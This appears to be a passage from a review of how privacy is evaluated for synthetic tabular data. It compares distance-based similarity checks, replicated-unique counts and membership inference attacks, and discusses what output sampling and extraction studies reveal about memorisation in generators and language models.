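An evaluator could add a check for unique values, but Yao and colleagues object that this would cover only one kind of leak. Other leaks come from combinations of columns or from quirks of a particular data set. A distance measure relies on an assumption about what a leak looks like, whereas an attack learns from examples which traces matter.

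The pass mark is also a percentile, so it can miss a few close copies. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, built a table from an imperceptibly shifted copy of every outlier in a small training set, plus a single point repeated many times. The repeated point made up nearly the whole table and so determined the percentile, and the table passed all three conditions. A table that reproduced the held-out records also passed, although those records belong to real people too.

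### Matches that mean little, and gaps that mean a lot

Checks for exact matches can also raise false alarms, because a good synthetic table matches some real rows exactly. In a table with only sex, age group and region, thousands of people share each combination, so nearly every synthetic row will match somebody. In *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, a paper from Italy's national statistics institute, Massoli and Spagnuolo (2026) add that the absence of matches does not prove privacy either.

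One remedy is to ignore common combinations of attributes. *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2024) recommends counting "replicated uniques", combinations that belong to exactly one person in the real data and exactly one row in the synthetic data. In a Polish survey of 5,000 people, 48% of respondents had a unique combination of sex, age, region and size of town. For 15% of respondents, that combination was also unique in the synthetic data.

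This count removes the matches on common records, but it doesn't establish copying either. If about one Pole in 5,000 has a certain combination, a fresh survey of 5,000 people would include exactly one such person 37% of the time. The synthetic table kept 15 of the 48 percentage points, or about 31%, and a generator that had copied nobody might do the same. Raab and colleagues are concerned instead that an intruder who finds a unique match may believe it and act on it, whatever produced it.

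Removing synthetic rows that are too similar to training rows can reveal those training rows through the gaps it leaves, as Platzer and Reutterer warned. Ganev and De Cristofaro list three companies that filter this way, and they demonstrated the leak with points in the plane. They drew 100,000 synthetic data sets directly from the true distribution, deleted the points closest to training records, and plotted the rest. Holes appeared around the outliers, where there were few other points to fill them. No model was trained on the data, so the filter caused the entire leak. Finding holes this way is harder in tables with many columns, unless the attacker already has a particular record in mind.

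Publishing the results of a distance test can also leak information about the private records. The evaluator computes the results from those records without adding noise, so someone who can request results for many tables can compare them to learn about individual records.

### A cheap screen, or none at all

Distance tests do catch wholesale copying. In *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the ratio rule, with a threshold of one third, to rows generated by TabSyn, a diffusion model. The rule flagged up to 80% of the rows for one data set and about 20% for another. Because the rule also flags some new rows, the 20% is harder to interpret than the 80%.

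*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for using distance as a first screen. The study created known leaks by mixing real training rows into unseen ones, and the distance score rose in proportion to the share of training rows. Overtraining a generator until its validation loss was twice the optimum raised the score from almost 0 to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores agreed closely with those of simple attacks and took between 7 and 135 seconds to compute. The study did not include the strong attacks that retrain the generator.

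Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) did include them in *ReMIA*. Their distance score detected a risk in 3 of 33 combinations of data and generator, while a retraining attack on an outlier detected a risk in 19 of the 21 combinations where it could be run. The table gives some of their results for the US census data, where chance level is 50%.

| Generator | Distance score | Attack on a typical record | Attack on an outlier |
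|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 76.4% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| synthpop | 56.6% | 66.9% | 79.0% |
| PrivBayes, with very weak privacy protection | 34.0% | 66.0% | 80.3% |
| CTGAN | 12.5% | 54.2% | 59.2% |

The distance score works for BayNet, which leaks the most about typical records. It fails for PrivBayes, probably because rows too far from the real data hide the leak, as they can in the three-sample test. By contrast, every BayNet table for the same census data passed under Yao and colleagues' pass mark. Scassola and colleagues compare distances without a pass mark at a low percentile, which may explain the difference. If so, part of the failure that Yao and colleagues found comes from the pass mark and not from distance itself.

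Both studies have authors from Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data, but they reach different conclusions. The earlier one favours distance scores because they are fast and stable, while the later one calls them unreliable. The results are compatible because the first study deliberately introduced whole rows and heavy overfitting, while the second looked for the influence of single records.

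The practical argument for a screen is that it takes far less computation than a retraining attack. The retraining attack in *ReMIA* needed 1,200 trained generators and at least 20 times as much extra data as the training set, while the distance score took less than 0.2 seconds. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases synthetic versions of billions of records every week and could not retrain many generators before each release. Scassola and colleagues propose a compromise that trains the generator only twice, on two partly different sets, and tests whether a classifier can match real records to the right set. This test detected a risk in 24 of the 33 combinations.

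Yao and colleagues want researchers and companies to replace distance tests entirely with membership inference. They point out that recent papers on diffusion models for tables often rely on distance alone to support their privacy claims. *Neighborhood Watch (2026)* reports that attacks can succeed against another kind of generator, which combines neighbouring records, even when distance measures indicate safety. The experts consulted by Pilgram and colleagues agreed that privacy reports should not rely on similarity scores alone.

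The objection is strongest against reporting a pass. If a synthetic table is much closer to the training data than held-out records are, it should not be released, and it makes sense to run a one-second distance check for this before running attacks for weeks. A pass only justifies moving on to the attacks. *CoRTeC* (2026) combines the two, reporting distances alongside four membership attacks. It also includes a positive control, in which real training rows are presented as synthetic, to confirm that the attacks can detect a leak.

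### What ordinary sampling leaves out

Checking a sample of outputs gives only a lower bound on what the model has memorised. Suppose a model can reproduce 1,000 training records, each with a probability of one in ten million per output. A sample of 10,000 outputs would contain one copy on average, leaving the other 999 records undetected. If the sample contains no copies, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 outputs are copies. This limits how often the model copies in ordinary use, but not how much it could reproduce for someone looking for a particular record.

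For large models, the samples tested can be tiny compared with the training data. Merrill and colleagues sampled half a million tokens from Pythia, which was trained on a corpus of 334 billion. Even if every sampled token had been copied, the sample could have contained at most 0.00015% of the corpus.

Ganev and De Cristofaro tested this on tabular data. Ordinary sampling from five generators trained on US census data recovered between 0% and 44% of the outliers in the training set, and a targeted search recovered between 78% and 95%. The search also used the results of the distance tests, so some of the increase comes from information leaked by the tests rather than by the generators.

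A language model can memorise an entire work even when its average rate of memorisation is low. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models (2025)* estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a large collection of books. Yet it had memorised effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. Across 200 books, the researchers could recover less than 2% of most and more than 10% of many.

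Membership attacks also give lower bounds on leakage. In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) tested generators that use differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the result. A number ε sets the limit, so that one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about e^ε. For a generator called MST with ε set to 4, an attack that used only the synthetic data gave an estimate of 0.00 for ε, meaning it detected no leakage. An attack with access to the trained model gave an estimate of 3.10, which corresponds to a factor of about 22. A hospital that releases only a synthetic table may be reassured by the first estimate, but one that also releases the generator should plan for the second.
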